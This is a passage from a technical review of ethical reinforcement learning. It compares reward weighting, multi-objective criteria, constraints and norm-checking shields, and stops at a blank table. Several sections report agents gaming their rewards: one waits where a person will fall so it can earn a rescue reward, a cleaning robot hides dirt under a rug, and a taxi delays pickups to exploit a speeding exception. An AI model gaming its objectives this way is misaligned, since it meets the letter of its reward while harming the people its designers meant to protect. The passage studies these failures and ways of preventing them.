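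A designer who guessed a weight of 7.1 would have avoided this problem, since the ethical policy would score 2.29 and the policy that stops before the goal would score −1.59. At a fixed weight w, an error that changes the ethical returns by at most δ changes the weighted sums by at most w·δ, so small errors usually have small effects. The embedding removes this protection because it raises the weight until even the smallest difference in ethical return outweighs the whole task reward. The approximate search by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues happens to restore some of the protection, because a difference of 0.0056 would easily fall within a tolerance like theirs.

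Strict priority works poorly for a long list of minor courtesies, because each courtesy gets the same precedence over the task as the norm against hurting people, and each adds another chance of a mistake. A designer who uses the embedding should therefore limit the ethical reward to acts that ought to override the task.

### Experiments with flawed rewards

Dargasz observed something similar to the standing-still example in an agent trained with the embedding and a weight of 2.39. A person was in the water, unable to get out but not in danger of drowning. When Dargasz placed the agent one step from its delivery point, it walked around that cell, probably because reaching it would have ended the episode and the agent would have lost the reward for the rescue. Dargasz blames the training set-up, not the reward, and points out that a real robot would continue with the next package. But the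 two are hard to separate, because which policy maximises a reward depends on when the episode ends.

In 1,000 test episodes, another agent trained this way delivered every package, pushed nobody off the bridge and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes that needed one. But it had learned where a person walking along the shore would fall in, and it went there and waited for the fall. The ethical reward was for rescues, so preventing the fall would have earned nothing.

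Dargasz's own design uses explicit reasoning to decide which duty applies, but the agent learns how to fulfil it from hand-written rewards. Here too the agent met the terms of the reward without behaving as intended. According to the module that supplied moral feedback, the agent should have stayed off the bridge while somebody was on it. The reward penalised only actual pushes, so the agent kept stepping onto the bridge. The reward for rescues came once nobody was left in the water, so the agent saved the nearest person first, who could be somebody it had just pushed in.

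Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment where the gap between the reward and the intended result can be measured. A cleaning robot has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt on a five-by-five grid. It can carry the dirt to a bin, one patch at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering a patch raises the count as much as removing it. Osei trained a deep Q-network for 500 episodes with the sensor's count as the reward. The final policy reached a count of 23 out of a possible 24 and took no dirt to the bin.

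Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still holding dirt at the end of the episode, which amounts to writing two norms and giving them a weight. The new agent reached the same count of 23, covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei writes that the penalty eliminated the exploits, but the paper records one penalised event for this agent. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have picked up a patch and never delivered it. Discounting may have contributed. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away weighs less than the immediate gain of 1 for picking up dirt, so the agent does better by picking up a patch and keeping it than by leaving it on the floor. Demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch, also helped the agent.

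Osei proves that in this environment the rise in the sensor's count always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of exploits. Penalising the exploits therefore corrects the reward exactly. The proof depends on a complete list of the exploits, which Osei had from designing the environment to contain them. The study also used a single fixed layout, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

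*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that language models trained with reinforcement learning can improve faster when developers give mediocre outputs a lower reward than they deserve. The embedding theorem, however, concerns which policy is optimal at the end, not progress during training.

### Inspecting the norms and the policies

A defender of the method can reply that people can read hand-written norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) gave this as one reason not to learn the ethical reward from observation, since an agent that learns this way has no explicit representation of the moral norms. Separate rewards also make it easier to see what the agent is trading off. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise moral rewards that compress everything into a single number, because this hides trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the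 reward. They describe learning with several objectives as auditable.

Somebody reading the list would probably notice a bonus for standing still, but a missing norm is much harder to spot because everything on the list is correct. A correct norm can also have loopholes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for formally complying with a norm while evading its purpose, and reports that examples have already appeared in research on ethical reinforcement learning. An agent would be avoiding a norm in this way if it took another street so that it never came within reach of a fallen pedestrian.

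A more distinctive reply is that the exact algorithm computes the convex hull, so the designer can examine the candidate policies before any agent learns them. With the bonus of 0.1 for standing still, the hull would contain a policy with an individual return of −3.33, and the designer would immediately see the problem by simulating it. Examining the policies this way is a good safeguard and takes almost no extra work.

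However, the algorithm uses the flawed reward to decide which policies belong to the hull. Without the praise, the ethical policy has the same ethical return as the regimented one and a lower individual return, so the algorithm removes it. The designer sees only the unethical and regimented policies, and the regimented one looks like the right choice. Only somebody who expected the agent to use the bin would notice that a policy is missing.

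The hull is also useful only for small environments that the designer has modelled correctly. Dargasz tried to compute the weight for a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four people, and stopped after two hours without a result. On a smaller map, Dargasz trained an agent with the embedding and then moved the place where people fell into the water from the shore to a bridge. The agent had carried out every rescue on the original map, but it carried out only 61 of 791 on the new one. The ethical reward was the same on both maps, and inspecting the hull of the original map would not have revealed the problem.

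### Learning or auditing the reward

People can make mistakes when they write rewards, so one alternative is to learn the reward from human judgements. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) tested this with an autonomous-vehicle agent that was supposed to follow utilitarian ethics. When the agent learned from a reward built into the environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. When it learned from human ratings, it got stuck on swerving left and its accuracy levelled off near 50%. The learned reward stopped changing while the agent's true utility continued to fall. The paper attributes this to raters rewarding choices that looked heroic instead of judging the outcomes. In an ethical embedding, the algorithm would have given this preference priority over everything else.

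More careful raters might not solve the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that partly value something for what it leads to. Their agent cycles through three states. It usually has to spend a long time in the first, where it earns nothing. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward. If the goal is worth 100 and a full cycle takes about 100 steps, an agent that keeps cycling earns about 1 per step on average.

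Now suppose that a flawed reward gives 5 to the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while one that continues earns only about 1, so the agent stays. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Praise for good deeds can easily contain this mistake, since many of them are good because of what they achieve. Donating apples matters because it keeps others from starving, but the agents in the gathering game earned the same bonus even when nobody was hungry.

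Marklund and colleagues also prove that learning from human choices can produce this error. People often prefer a step because of where it leads, but the standard method assumes that they judge only its immediate reward. If people compare single steps and the method has unlimited data, the reward it learns equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example, maximising that reward again leads to the worst policy. Comparisons of longer sequences produce a mixture of reward and long-term value, which can have the same effect. The worst-policy theorem covers only this example, but the researchers expect the problem to occur more widely.

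Auditing is the remaining option. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) tested automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The detectors found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Countermeasures reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions, but were harder to apply in practice. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) modifies test environments for agents based on language models so that a program can reliably verify whether an agent has exploited the reward.

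Detectors like these could help with agents that have found a way around the intended task, but they are less suited to an incomplete ethical reward. An agent that ignores the bin because the reward gives no credit for using it has not exploited anything, so a detector would need its own description of ethical behaviour to flag this.

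## What a weighted sum of average returns cannot express

Even with a flawless ethical reward, the embedding can only express preferences that can be written as a sum of expected returns with fixed weights. Some people want a compromise between ethics and the task, but the policy they want may not be optimal for any weights. Others care how violations are distributed over episodes, but an expected return measures only the average.

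### Compromises that no weight selects

Roijers and colleagues describe the owner of a mining company who can send equipment to one of three sites. The first site has one mineral, the second has another, and the third has a little of both. Suppose the returns are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies two clients with different interests. With weights of w and 1 − w, the sites score 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. One of the first two always scores at least 1.5, so no choice of w selects the third.

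Strict priority avoids this problem because the ethical-optimal vector is always a corner of the convex hull. But an owner might be content with good enough conduct. Suppose the owner in the civility game wants an ethical return of at least 1 and, given that, the highest possible individual return. Of the five policies in the first table of this reference, the half-measure is the best for this owner, with returns of (1.2, 1), but no weight selects it. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives minimum requirements of this kind as a typical case of nonlinear preferences.

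*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) confirms the problem in a treasure-hunting game whose Pareto front curves inwards. A learner that used weighted sums missed solutions on the inward-curving part, while an algorithm that searches for the whole Pareto front found most of them.

Other scalarisations can reach such policies. The Tchebycheff function, for example, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The full function also adds a small term to break ties. If the ideal is (3, 3) and both weights are 0.5, the first two mining sites have a largest weighted shortfall of 1.5 and the third has one of 1, so the function prefers the third. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), a weighted sum finds only two of three Pareto-optimal policies, and a Tchebycheff function finds all three.

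However, if the owner may choose at random, the third site is no longer the best compromise. Flipping a coin between the first two gives an average of (1.5, 1.5), which beats (1, 1) on both objectives. Randomising also beats the half-measure in the civility game. An agent that follows the ethical policy with a probability of 42% and the regimented one otherwise has average returns of about (1.57, 1), compared with (1.2, 1) for the half-measure. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states more generally that, with randomised policies, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy.

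The right weights don't always determine the right policy. With equal weights, the first two mining sites and every mixture of them score 1.5, so a learner may settle on always visiting the first site, which leaves one client with nothing. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) show this with the same three return vectors in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

Randomising can also be objectionable in itself. Roijers and colleagues say that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. In the mining example, flipping a coin between the first two sites balances the minerals only on average, and one client still gets nothing each time. If the choice recurs within an episode, the agent can alternate instead. With a discount factor of 0.7, alternating between the first two sites returns about (5.9, 4.1), while always visiting the third returns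 (3.3, 3.3). The limitation therefore matters most for choices an agent makes once per episode, when every episode has to be acceptable.

### Averages and single episodes

Suppose policy A violates a norm once in every episode. Policy B violates it ten times in one episode out of ten and never in the others. Both average one violation per episode, so with a fixed penalty per violation and no discounting they have the same normative return, and no weight can distinguish them.

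Whether one is morally worse depends on the harm. If each violation harms a different person equally, the total harm is the same. If the violations expose one person to a poison, B is worse, because ten exposures in a row may kill while a single one does nothing. If a single violation ruins an episode for everybody involved, A is worse, because it ruins every episode.

To express such judgements, a designer needs a utility function u, which turns a list of returns into one number. There are two places to apply it. Let G be the list of returns from one episode and E the average over episodes:

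Utility of the average return: u(E[G])

Average utility of each episode's return: E[u(G)]

Researchers call these scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). Hayes and colleagues note that most work on multi-objective learning uses SER, while game theory mostly uses ESR. The table shows both for policies A and B, where v is the number of violations.

| Utility | Utility of the average, A and B | Average utility, A | Average utility, B |
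|---|---|---|---|
| −v | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −v² | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| 1 if v is at most 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 if v is 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first utility is linear, so the two criteria agree, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. For any utility other than a weighted sum, with or without an added constant, the criteria give different values for some policy. A and B have equal average returns, so the utility of the average is always the same for both. The average utility can be higher for either one, depending on u, so the moral judgement is made in choosing u.

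The 2022 definition of an ethical policy also avoids this problem. It requires a normative return of 0, and because penalties are never positive, the average can be 0 only if no episode incurs a penalty. The distribution of returns across episodes matters when some violations are unavoidable or tolerated, or when an agent hasn't learned the optimal policy.

### A study of violations per episode

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much the choice of criterion matters in practice. Their agents play Craftax, a survival game in which they gather resources and fight creatures. The researchers added three ethical rules, each of which makes the game harder to play well:

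- No Killing: the agent must not kill harmless animals, which are an easy source of food. It can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability: the agent must not harvest more than eight units of wood per episode.
- Proportional Force: the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

Each violation has an ethical reward of −10, and there is no reward for good deeds. The researchers compared four ways of training:

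- A single reward adds the penalty to the game reward. In some versions, the episode also ends after the first or the fourth violation.
- A weighted sum uses ethical weights from 0.1 to 10.
- A Lagrangian method sets a limit on the average number of violations per episode and adjusts the penalty during training to meet it.
- A per-episode utility gives credit for the game return only if the episode stays within a budget of k violations.

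With R for the game return and v for the number of violations, the last method's utility for a budget of k is

u = σ(12·(k + 0.5 − v))·R − v

where σ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for positive numbers and close to 0 for negative ones. Suppose that R is 34 and k is 1. The first violation then lowers the utility by about 1 and the second by about 35. A first killing gains the agent about 2.5 points in the game, so one is worthwhile but a second is not.

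To train agents on this utility, the researchers reward each step with the change in u that it causes. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode. The agent also observes its running totals, since the best action depends on how much of the budget it has used.

Without ethical training, the agent scored 37.1 on average and killed a harmless animal in 95% of episodes. Every method could bring violations close to zero, but the score then fell to about 31 or 32. Between these extremes, all the methods lay on about the same curve of average score against average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this, because weighted sums already trace the outer edge of the averages that any policy can attain.

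The distributions over about 2,400 episodes per agent were different. These are the No Killing agents that the researchers compared:

| Training | Score | Episodes with a killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
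| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the per-episode budget stayed within it in 99.6% of episodes. To check whether the extra information about running totals explained this, the researchers gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. Those agents' worst episodes hardly improved, so the utility seems to explain the result.

The weighted-sum agent committed 0.0030 violations per step, compared with 0.0017 for the per-episode agent, so part of the difference was already visible in the averages. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison favorable to the weighted sum because that agent has a slightly higher score, but on the shared curve a higher score comes with more violations.

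The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer because the two agents have nearly the same score and violation rate. The per-episode agent exceeded one killing less often, but only by 0.9 percentage points, and it killed something in more episodes. Someone who thinks even one killing is too many would prefer the Lagrangian agent.

Allowing more violations didn't raise the agent's score. With budgets of 1, 2 and 4 violations, it scored 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, while the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10.

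The difference was larger in the Sustainability task, where the per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. This result is less reliable because one of only three training runs collapsed. The paper also reports that the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes. If both figures for this agent came from the same set of episodes, that average would have to be at least 2, because every episode in the worst tenth would have more than one violation. Proportional Force tested very little because even agents without ethical training almost never broke the rule.

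The study gives a designer who wants no violations little reason to abandon weighted sums. With a budget of zero, the per-episode agent scored 30.9, and the strictest weighted sums scored about the same with almost no violations.

### Max-min and risk-averse criteria

Park and colleagues maximize the smallest expected return instead of a weighted sum, so that no objective is neglected. Of the five policies in the first table, this max-min criterion selects the half-measure, whose smaller return is 1, compared with 0.59 for the ethical policy. But the choice depends on the scale of the rewards. If every ethical reward is divided by ten, the embedding's target doesn't change, but the max-min criterion selects the ethical policy, whose smaller return is now 0.24, compared with 0.1 for the half-measure.

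Their algorithm searches for suitable weights as it learns and favours random choices between actions that are almost equally good. In a simulation of traffic lights with four directions, the direction with the longest waits had a return of −1,455, compared with −2,397 under an agent that weighted all directions equally. Each time the algorithm decides how to change the weights, it needs to update around 20 slightly different copies of its neural network. It would still flip a coin between the first two mining sites, because it takes the minimum of average returns.

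A risk-averse criterion takes into account how violations are distributed across episodes, for example by minimising the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes. This average is 1 for policy A and 10 for policy B. The designer has to choose the fraction, and too large a fraction can hide rare episodes with many violations. If an agent commits ten violations in one episode out of a thousand and none in the others, the average in the worst tenth is only 0.1. A smaller fraction would give that episode more weight, but the agent would then learn from fewer episodes.

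Criteria that judge whole episodes are also harder to optimise, because the utility of an episode's totals is not the sum of the utilities of its steps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this invalidates the Bellman equation, the step-by-step rule behind Q-learning. The best action can also depend on the rewards already received. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent wants the smaller of its two totals to be as large as possible and can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4), which makes the smaller total 7 instead of 3. If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5), which makes the smaller total 5 instead of 4.

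Peng, Tian and Fain therefore let the policy depend on the time and the reward collected so far. Their algorithm finds approximately optimal policies for smooth utilities and a fixed number of objectives. Some utilities have no optimal policy. Suppose an owner wants the highest individual return that keeps the ethical return above zero. An agent that mixes the regimented policy with a small chance of the ethical one can always do better by making that chance smaller, but the chance can't be zero. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the Barcelona group, characterises the utilities that guarantee an optimal policy.

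The ethical embedding could include a simple per-episode rule. The designer would add a running count of violations to the state and make the penalty depend on it, so that a second violation is penalized more heavily than the first. The result is still a finite multi-objective MDP, so the existence theorem applies. Counting up to ten violations would multiply the number of states by 11. Discounting complicates this because it shrinks the penalty for later violations. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, discounting shifted the score by up to three or four points.

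One criterion may not be enough when harm can arise over several timescales. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) considers three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose in one day, a high total in a month and a high long-term average can each cause harm. When the agent optimised the monthly utility, it rotated the tasks and kept everyone near the limit. When it optimised the utility of the long-term average, it protected the two experienced workers and exposed the third. Combining all three timescales had the same effect to an even greater degree. The utility flattens out at high doses, so further exposure hardly lowers the score once a worker is far above the limit, and a better criterion can't make up for that.

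### Objections to scoring ethics

All of these criteria still turn conduct into a number. Some critics object, for example, that duties are not quantities an agent can trade. With an ethical weight, a large enough reward can outweigh hitting a person, whereas many people would say that no reward could justify breaking a duty not to hurt others.

Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik raise a related problem in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Numbers can always be added, but moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and a single ethical reward can represent only one kind. They acknowledge that the Barcelona group's value systems can represent several, but object to the fixed ranking. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

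They also argue that achievement, the value that represents the agent's own task, is a matter of self-interest, not morality. If it ranks above a moral value, the agent learns to put its own interest before that value. This is a fair criticism of the label, but in the car example it would matter much more if achievement ranked above safety than if it ranked above comfort.

Ghasemi and Crowley object from the standpoint of virtue ethics, which judges character before individual acts. They regard a virtue as a disposition that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change, so a high ethical return in one environment can't show that an agent has one. They propose reversing the incentives or replacing the other agents, then checking whether the behaviour lasts. The agent Dargasz trained with the embedding would have failed such a test, since it stopped carrying out most rescues when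 people fell into the water at a different place.

One method that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend gives the agent a model of virtuous behaviour and subtracts a penalty from its reward when it departs from that model. But the size of the penalty is another weight, so the agent is still maximising a single number. Ghasemi and Crowley recognise this difficulty and ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing ethics to a scalar.

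A further objection is that acting well means responding to the right reasons. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, one person donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, and another makes the same donation because it looks good. Both do the right thing, but only the first responds fittingly to the situation. An agent in an ethical environment takes the garbage to the bin because this maximises its reward, and would do the same if the reward had nothing to do with civility.

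Defenders of the embedding can reply that a large enough weight reproduces strict priority in behaviour. In a finite environment, the optimal agent then never gives up ethical return for task return, because no available gain in task return is large enough to outweigh a duty. If the purpose is to keep pedestrians safe from a robot, the robot's behaviour is what matters. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves use a broad definition of a moral agent, which requires only that its actions can cause moral good or evil.

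This answers the complaint about trading duties well, as long as the environment stays the same. After a change like the new road in the car example, the agent may hit somebody to save time, which a person who regarded the duty as binding would not do. The reply also doesn't answer critics who reject a fixed ranking, because it only shows that the agent follows the ranking.

It also doesn't address reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik want a system to justify its decisions by pointing to what counts for and against each option, which takes more than reporting that it maximised the reward. The Barcelona designer could partly justify a decision this way, since the norms and evaluations behind the reward are explicit, but the agent couldn't, because the embedding adds everything together before the agent receives it.

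## Ranked learning, constraints and norm checking instead of weights

The ethical embedding adds the two rewards together before the agent receives them, while other methods keep them separate. Some rank the objectives while the agent learns, some set a limit on violations, and some use a program to check each action against a list of norms. Most of these methods don't require the designer to compute an ethical weight in advance, but they often need another number instead.

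### Learning from a ranking

The ranked version of Q-learning in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* keeps one table of estimated returns for each objective. In each state, the agent discards every action whose estimated ethical return falls more than a tolerance τ below the best. From the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest estimated individual return. It applies the same filter when it updates its tables, so its estimates of individual return are based only on actions that pass it.

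The tolerance is necessary because the agent's estimates are noisy. Suppose two actions both have a true ethical return of 1, but the agent estimates these returns at 1.001 and 0.998. Without a tolerance, it would discard the second action even if that action were much better for its task.

In a finite environment, the agent provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if it keeps trying every action and the tolerance τ is small enough. As printed, the theorem requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the true returns of any two actions. If two actions tie, that difference is 0 and no τ qualifies, yet the individual objective only matters when actions tie on the ethical one. The condition makes sense if it covers only nonzero differences, but a designer usually can't know the smallest of these beforehand.

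A tolerance τ that allows only a small loss of ethical return at each decision can cause an agent to lose all of it. Suppose an agent stands next to a bin, would earn an ethical reward of 1 for using it, and earns a little on its own task for each step it spends on something else. With a discount factor of 0.99, using the bin one step later lowers the ethical return from 1 to 0.99. If τ is 0.02, the agent accepts this loss and postpones. It then faces the same choice again, and because each comparison assumes that it will act ethically from the next step on, it never uses the bin.

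In general, the loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). In this example the bound is 2, so it does not rule out losing a bonus of 1. The same bound holds for the second objective. The loss on the third is unbounded, because the tolerance can admit an action that looks fine on the first two objectives but is arbitrarily bad on the third.

Some algorithms instead use a threshold, a return that counts as good enough. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give the example of a journey, where arriving "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a tolerance and arriving within 30 minutes is a threshold. They show that thresholds fail in a simple maze, where the agent should reach a goal and, less importantly, avoid bad tiles. If the threshold equals the reward at the goal, discounting puts every action except the last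 step below it. The agent then considers only the goal, although a route that avoids the bad tiles exists. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

Tercan and Prabhu's own algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It improves the top objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then improves the next one only in directions that should not make the first worse. They tested it in two mazes of types that the table method fails on. In one, 7 of 10 training runs produced policies with a 90% success rate, and in the other, 4 of 10 did. This is better than the table method, but a designer would still have to test each trained agent.

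Ranked learning also works with neural networks, and MALPPO extends one such algorithm to several agents. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. On a large grid with unsafe squares, the neural version of the table method was the safest algorithm tested but earned no task reward.

### Setting a limit on violations

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one objective while keeping another within a limit. Here, it maximises V0 subject to Ve ≥ c, where c is the lowest acceptable ethical return. If the ethical reward consists only of penalties, this constraint limits expected violations.

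The usual way to solve such a problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and maximise

V0 + λ·(Ve − c)

For a fixed λ, the term λ·c is the same for every policy, so the agent is maximising V0 + λ·Ve. This is the weighted sum from the ethical embedding, with λ as the ethical weight. But here the algorithm learns the weight during training, with the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(c − Ve))

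where η is a small step size.

In the civility game, with the returns from the first table of this reference, the owner might want an ethical return of at least 1. When λ is slightly below 0.7, the agent prefers the regimented policy, whose ethical return is 0, so λ rises. When λ is above 0.7, the agent prefers the ethical policy, whose ethical return is 2.4, so λ falls. It settles around 0.7. The best policy for this owner is again the mixture that follows the ethical policy 42% of the time, but an algorithm that keeps only its latest policy may end up with either the ethical or the regimented policy.

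Now suppose the owner sets c to 2.4, the highest ethical return available. The multiplier rises until it passes 0.7, when the agent switches to the ethical policy and the multiplier stops. Its final value is a sufficient ethical weight, obtained without computing the convex hull. However, this value is just above the threshold, so a small learning error can bring back the regimented policy. The owner also has to know that 2.4 is attainable, because with c set to 2.5 the multiplier would rise forever. A ranking doesn't require knowing the highest attainable ethical return, which is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows how safe an agent can be.

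Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constraints cannot express an ordering of objectives. Tercan and Prabhu note that constrained MDPs allow no order of importance among the constraints. This is true of a single constrained problem. If a car cannot meet its limits on both collisions and bumps, the problem has no solution and does not specify which limit to relax.

A series of constrained problems can express the ordering, though. For the car on the grid, the designer first finds the highest possible safety return, which is 0. The designer then maximises comfort among the policies with a safety return of 0, and finally maximises achievement among those that also do best on comfort. Solving these problems, one for each value, gives the lexicographically optimal policy. Tercan and Prabhu describe a similar procedure for thresholds, which adds constraints in order of importance until the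 agent can no longer meet them all. The objection is therefore about the extra work of solving several problems. The policy-based algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reduce that work by solving the whole series at once, with multipliers that change at different speeds.

Constraints can also express the preferences of an owner who wants an agent to always obey the norms but do good deeds only when they cause little delay. The designer requires VN = 0 and adds the evaluative reward to the task reward with a small weight.

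### Detecting violations with a reasoner

All of these methods need a way to determine when the agent has violated a norm. In the civility game, a designer can list the forbidden actions, but real rules have exceptions. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A program has to classify turning right as proceeding, apply a definition of "safe", and let the permission override the prohibition.

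Neufeld's system translates the current state and the norms into a logic designed for such exceptions. If a theorem prover derives that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty. In the Pac-Man experiment, the only duty was to be benevolent. Other rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. When Neufeld added explicit permission to eat the ghost, the trained agent again ate as many ghosts as an agent without norms.

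This set-up simplifies the weight result because there is no evaluative component and an ethical policy is one with the highest return from the penalties. A finite environment therefore always has an ethical policy. Neufeld also proves that, as with the Barcelona group's rewards, the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical.

One fixed penalty causes a problem when a norm specifies what the agent should do after breaking another. Suppose a car ought to brake and, if it doesn't brake, ought to swerve. The system gives swerving the same penalty as driving straight on.

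Changing a norm may also fail to change the agent's behaviour. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, Neufeld's agent estimated returns from a few features of the state, including the number of ghosts nearby. After Neufeld permitted eating blue ghosts, the agent still ate only 0.018 blue ghosts per game, because it couldn't tell the colours apart. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. An agent that ranked the norms first never left its starting position in this maze, because it could not violate any norm there.

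*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* replaces the theorem prover with arguments from several stakeholders. For an autonomous taxi, the company argues that taxis may stop on the road to pick up customers, and the police reply that this exception doesn't apply if there is a parking space nearby. If the norm against stopping still holds after these arguments are weighed and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

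The taxi keeps separate tables for violations and reward, and ranks violations first. In one example, stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and one violation. Driving to the parking space has an expected reward of 40 at 30 km/h or 60 at 50 km/h, both without a violation, and 80 at 70 km/h with one violation. The taxi therefore drives at 50 km/h. A weighted sum would give the same result with any weight above 40 on violations, but the thesis rejects penalties because an unbounded reward could always outweigh them. This objection is fair when the weight is a guess, but it doesn't affect the existence theorem, because rewards in a finite MDP are bounded.

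After two million training steps on a ten-by-ten grid, the taxi earned 77 out of a possible 79 without a violation. In a second version, it earned the maximum of 140.5, but it also learned to wait until evening before picking up its passenger, because the company's exception for late customers then allowed it to speed. This complied with every norm as written, so neither a ranking nor a larger weight would have stopped it.

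### Filtering forbidden actions

A reasoner can also block forbidden actions, and researchers then call it a shield. A shield prevents a violation whenever a permitted action is available. When Neufeld added one to an ordinary Pac-Man agent after training, the agent ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns only at the gate that it may not cross private land and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start.

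Training with the shield can solve this. Dargasz tested a delivery robot on a map where a person permanently blocked one of the two bridges. The robot first learned its route without the shield and then made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes, because it kept trying to enter the blocked bridge. When it trained with the shield, it delivered every package over the other bridge.

Dargasz's robot combines a shield with explicit rules that derive its two duties, which are not to push people off the bridge and to rescue anyone in the water. A simulated moral judge corrects the robot and teaches it which duty has priority. Separate neural networks handle deliveries, rescues and the shield. Somebody fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 test episodes, and the robot carried out a rescue in each of those 631. It also pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which the duties conflicted.

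The reason-based robot always put the rescue first, even when the odds changed, whereas the agent trained with the ethical embedding waited for the bridge to clear. Every test began with a conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing somebody off the bridge. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot saved 761 people in 1,000 episodes and pushed 456 off the bridge. When that chance was 30%, it saved only 413 and pushed 450 off.

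The separate networks made the robot easier to adapt. After Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, only the rescue network needed retraining, for 7,000 episodes. The embedding needed a new weight, 2.2 instead of 1.95, and 30,000 episodes of training. The reason-based robot also carried out 568 of 577 rescues on the nine-by-nine map where the weight calculation ran for two hours without a result.

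### Norms that nobody has written down

Rules can cover speed limits and rights of way, but it is harder to write down how sharply a considerate driver accelerates. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses a shield for safety and legal rules and learns social norms from data. The agent has a reputation between 0 and 1 that multiplies its positive task rewards. Negative rewards get worse as the reputation falls. Violations lower the reputation immediately, and good conduct restores it at a rate that depends on parameter α.

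In a small example, an agent can reach its goal by three routes, two of which cross a lawn that people normally avoid. The table shows the return of each route:

| α | Steps to restore reputation | Worst violation | Lesser violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The designer lowers α until the route without violations has the highest return, so α has much the same role as the ethical weight. Unlike the weight, α doesn't depend on the scale of the task reward, because multiplying every task reward by ten multiplies all the returns by ten and doesn't change which route is best. A weakness is that once an agent's reputation is 0, further violations only lengthen its recovery.

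Varys and colleagues also trained a simulated car to cross a busy junction. The "human" drivers in their data, who were also simulated, took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. With α at 0.1, their car took about 225. With only the written rules it took 150 and accelerated aggressively, and with only the learned norms it took about 160 and crossed without giving way. Their car's behaviour did not differ significantly from the drivers' (p = 0.42), but this doesn't prove that the two are the same.

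### How the methods compare

| Method | Who must cooperate | What people write by hand | What is guaranteed | What scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
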